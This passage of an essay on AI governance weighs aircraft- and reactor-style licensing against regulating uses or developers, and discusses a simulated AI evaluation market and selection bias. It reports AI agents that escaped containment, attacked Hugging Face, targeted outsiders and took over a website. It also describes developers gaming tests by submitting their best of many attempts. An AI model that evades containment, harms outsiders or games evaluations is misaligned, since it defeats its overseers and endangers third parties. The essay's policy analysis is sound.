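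Companies can also make an agent more like an aircraft. Suppose the manufacturer's payment agent may only pay invoices, its vendor cannot change the model without approval, and each payment carries the operator's name and goes into a log. The agent then has a stable design, a defined use, countable exposure and an identifiable operator. A regulator could require these restrictions as a condition of a licence. They would make the agent much easier to test and insure, though they would not provide a theory of how the model behaves or stop criminals from attacking it.

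### The case for regulating uses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued against licensing in 2023, think comparing AI with tightly controlled technologies often leads to misguided policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that whether a capability is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish someone advertising shoes from someone stealing passwords. Email filters, bank controls and staff training can stop the theft without making the model refuse legitimate work. Most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI.

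In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, since its main techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A licensing system might therefore delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. To achieve more, governments would have to restrict published models, customers' access and perhaps research. Kapoor and Narayanan instead favor helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair their weaknesses.

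This is the strongest argument against relying on licences to prevent misuse, but it is less convincing when a developer's own agents cause the harm. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restricting AI companies is that it burdens firms that are not directly responsible. But OpenAI built, ran and failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most of them used a research model that had no customers, so regulating customers' uses would not have prevented the attack.

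*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that countries have little reason to compete by cutting safety, because the effects of accidents are mainly local. It considers nuclear power a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. The 2026 incidents fit the claim about local effects poorly, since agents under test harmed or targeted outsiders and took over a website in Germany. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to give a system access to important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less critical work. Britain's AI Security Institute had experience with earlier models but relied on it for too long as the models became more capable.

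Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a third approach, regulating large AI developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models or uses. Such rules could cover a developer's security, internal tests and response to warnings, whatever model it was working on. Aviation and nuclear regulators already do something similar when they inspect a manufacturer's quality system or watch a reactor's staff at work. This approach can be combined with regulation by use. For example, banking regulators could set rules for payment agents while a specialist authority oversees the companies that build frontier models.

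### Aircraft and reactors before mature standards

Aircraft and reactors lacked a mature science when governments began to license them, which gives supporters of the comparison a good reply to the complaint that AI lacks one. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had official approval when two broke up in flight in early 1954. Engineers had underestimated how quickly repeated changes in cabin pressure would weaken the metal. They established the cause by repeatedly pressurizing a fuselage in a water tank until it burst. In nuclear power, the study that established modern risk assessment appeared in 1975, when dozens of American reactors were already running.

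Regulation helped the aviation and nuclear industries develop their current standards. It gave engineers accident reports and test data, and gave companies a reason to study failures. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that transport had more than a century to develop safety standards, and that in the first decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. If governments had waited for mature standards before regulating, they might have waited a very long time.

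The reply justifies starting early with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reports and preserved logs, but not trusting an early licence as much as a modern type certificate. The Comet's approval, for example, gave passengers confidence that the science did not support.

Mengesha also doubts that AI governance has as much time to learn by trial and error as aviation and nuclear regulators had, because the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking. Those regulators learned from crashes and reactor accidents over decades. AI investigators may learn faster because they can search millions of records and rerun an agent's decisions, provided that developers keep the evidence and share it.

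### A simulation of AI evaluation

Historical comparisons can't show what would have happened under different rules, but a simulation can at least change one rule and hold everything else constant. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Each run covered 40 simulated months. The developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, while the others reacted to test scores and accidents. Language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in one version, and fixed rules made them in the other.

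Dave and colleagues present independent evaluation, mandatory disclosure and liability as interventions that the simulation could test, but report no experiments on them. Their main experiment tested whether hiding the details of a test would narrow the gap between a developer's published score and how well its product satisfied customers with matching needs. When the evaluator switched from public to private tests, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 tests and grew on the other three. It grew on those three in all ten runs with language models.

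One medical test had a public version that mainly rewarded knowledge and a private version that gave slightly more credit for reasoning, at which the simulated developers were stronger. Their scores rose, although their products had become no more useful to customers. A private safety test could have the same fault if its hidden scenarios reward skills that matter little in real work.

A smaller experiment let the evaluator sell developers extra attempts and early access to new tests. In the two pairs of runs with language models, the average gap widened slightly and the market became less concentrated. In 30 runs with fixed rules, however, the market tended to become more concentrated. Neither effect on concentration is well established, and two pairs of runs are too few to measure how much harm an evaluator's conflict of interest would do.

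The danger of extra attempts does not depend on the simulation, however. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Suppose an agent breaks its approval limit once in every 1,000 runs. It has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a breach. If its developer can repeat the whole test ten times and submit only the best result, the chance of a clean result rises to

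1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

An auditor therefore needs to see every attempt.

The simulation can suggest such problems but can't establish how common they are, and Dave and colleagues fairly describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. The researchers chose the formula for customer satisfaction and estimated what different customers need. There is no good way to check the results against a real market, because real companies' full capabilities and motives are not public. Language models that play different companies may also behave more alike than real managers would. The simulated regulator can order audits and impose sanctions, but products don't need its approval before release, so the simulation offers no evidence for or against licensing.

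### Selection bias in the choice of industries

People cite aviation and nuclear power so often in AI policy partly because they admire how these industries manage risk. Choosing examples this way makes regulation look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 industries adopt confidential reporting and accidents then fall sharply in five of them. A researcher who studies only those five will find an improvement every time, even though only a quarter of the industries improved that much. Even in those five, something other than reporting might have caused the fall.

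Brief comparisons can also idealise the chosen industry. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues for independent oversight of AI by citing aviation, medicines and financial auditing. It says aviation rejects manufacturers' self-attestation, but the FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. The auditing example is equally awkward, since Dave and colleagues list the largest audit firms, along with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, as evaluators whose independence suffered because they relied on payments from the companies they judged.

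Some researchers study failures. Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries includes a railway reporting system that few companies joined. Bommasani and colleagues examine how tobacco companies obscured the dangers of smoking, how energy companies knew about climate risks, and how early choices left the internet insecure. They also give shorter examples of successful rules, including building codes and seat belts, and say they do not assume AI companies share tobacco companies' motives. These cases help balance studies of successes, although choosing famous scandals can make regulation look less effective than it usually is.

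Studying less admired regulators also raises questions that a study of the FAA might miss. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the Fukushima nuclear accident on collusion between the government, regulators and the plant's operator. In the United States, one agency both collected royalties from offshore drilling and regulated its safety before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers over AI models to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American business.

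Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing industries for their resemblance to AI before looking at their safety records. Social media would be an obvious candidate, since its products change constantly and a few companies compete fiercely for users. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that investigators can usually trace transport accidents to a faulty product, while research on the harms of social media remains inconclusive. Some AI agents will resemble transport in this respect, and others will resemble social media. A payment agent that sends money to a thief leaves a clear loss to investigate, but an agent that gradually worsens a company's hiring decisions may never cause an event that anyone thinks to report.
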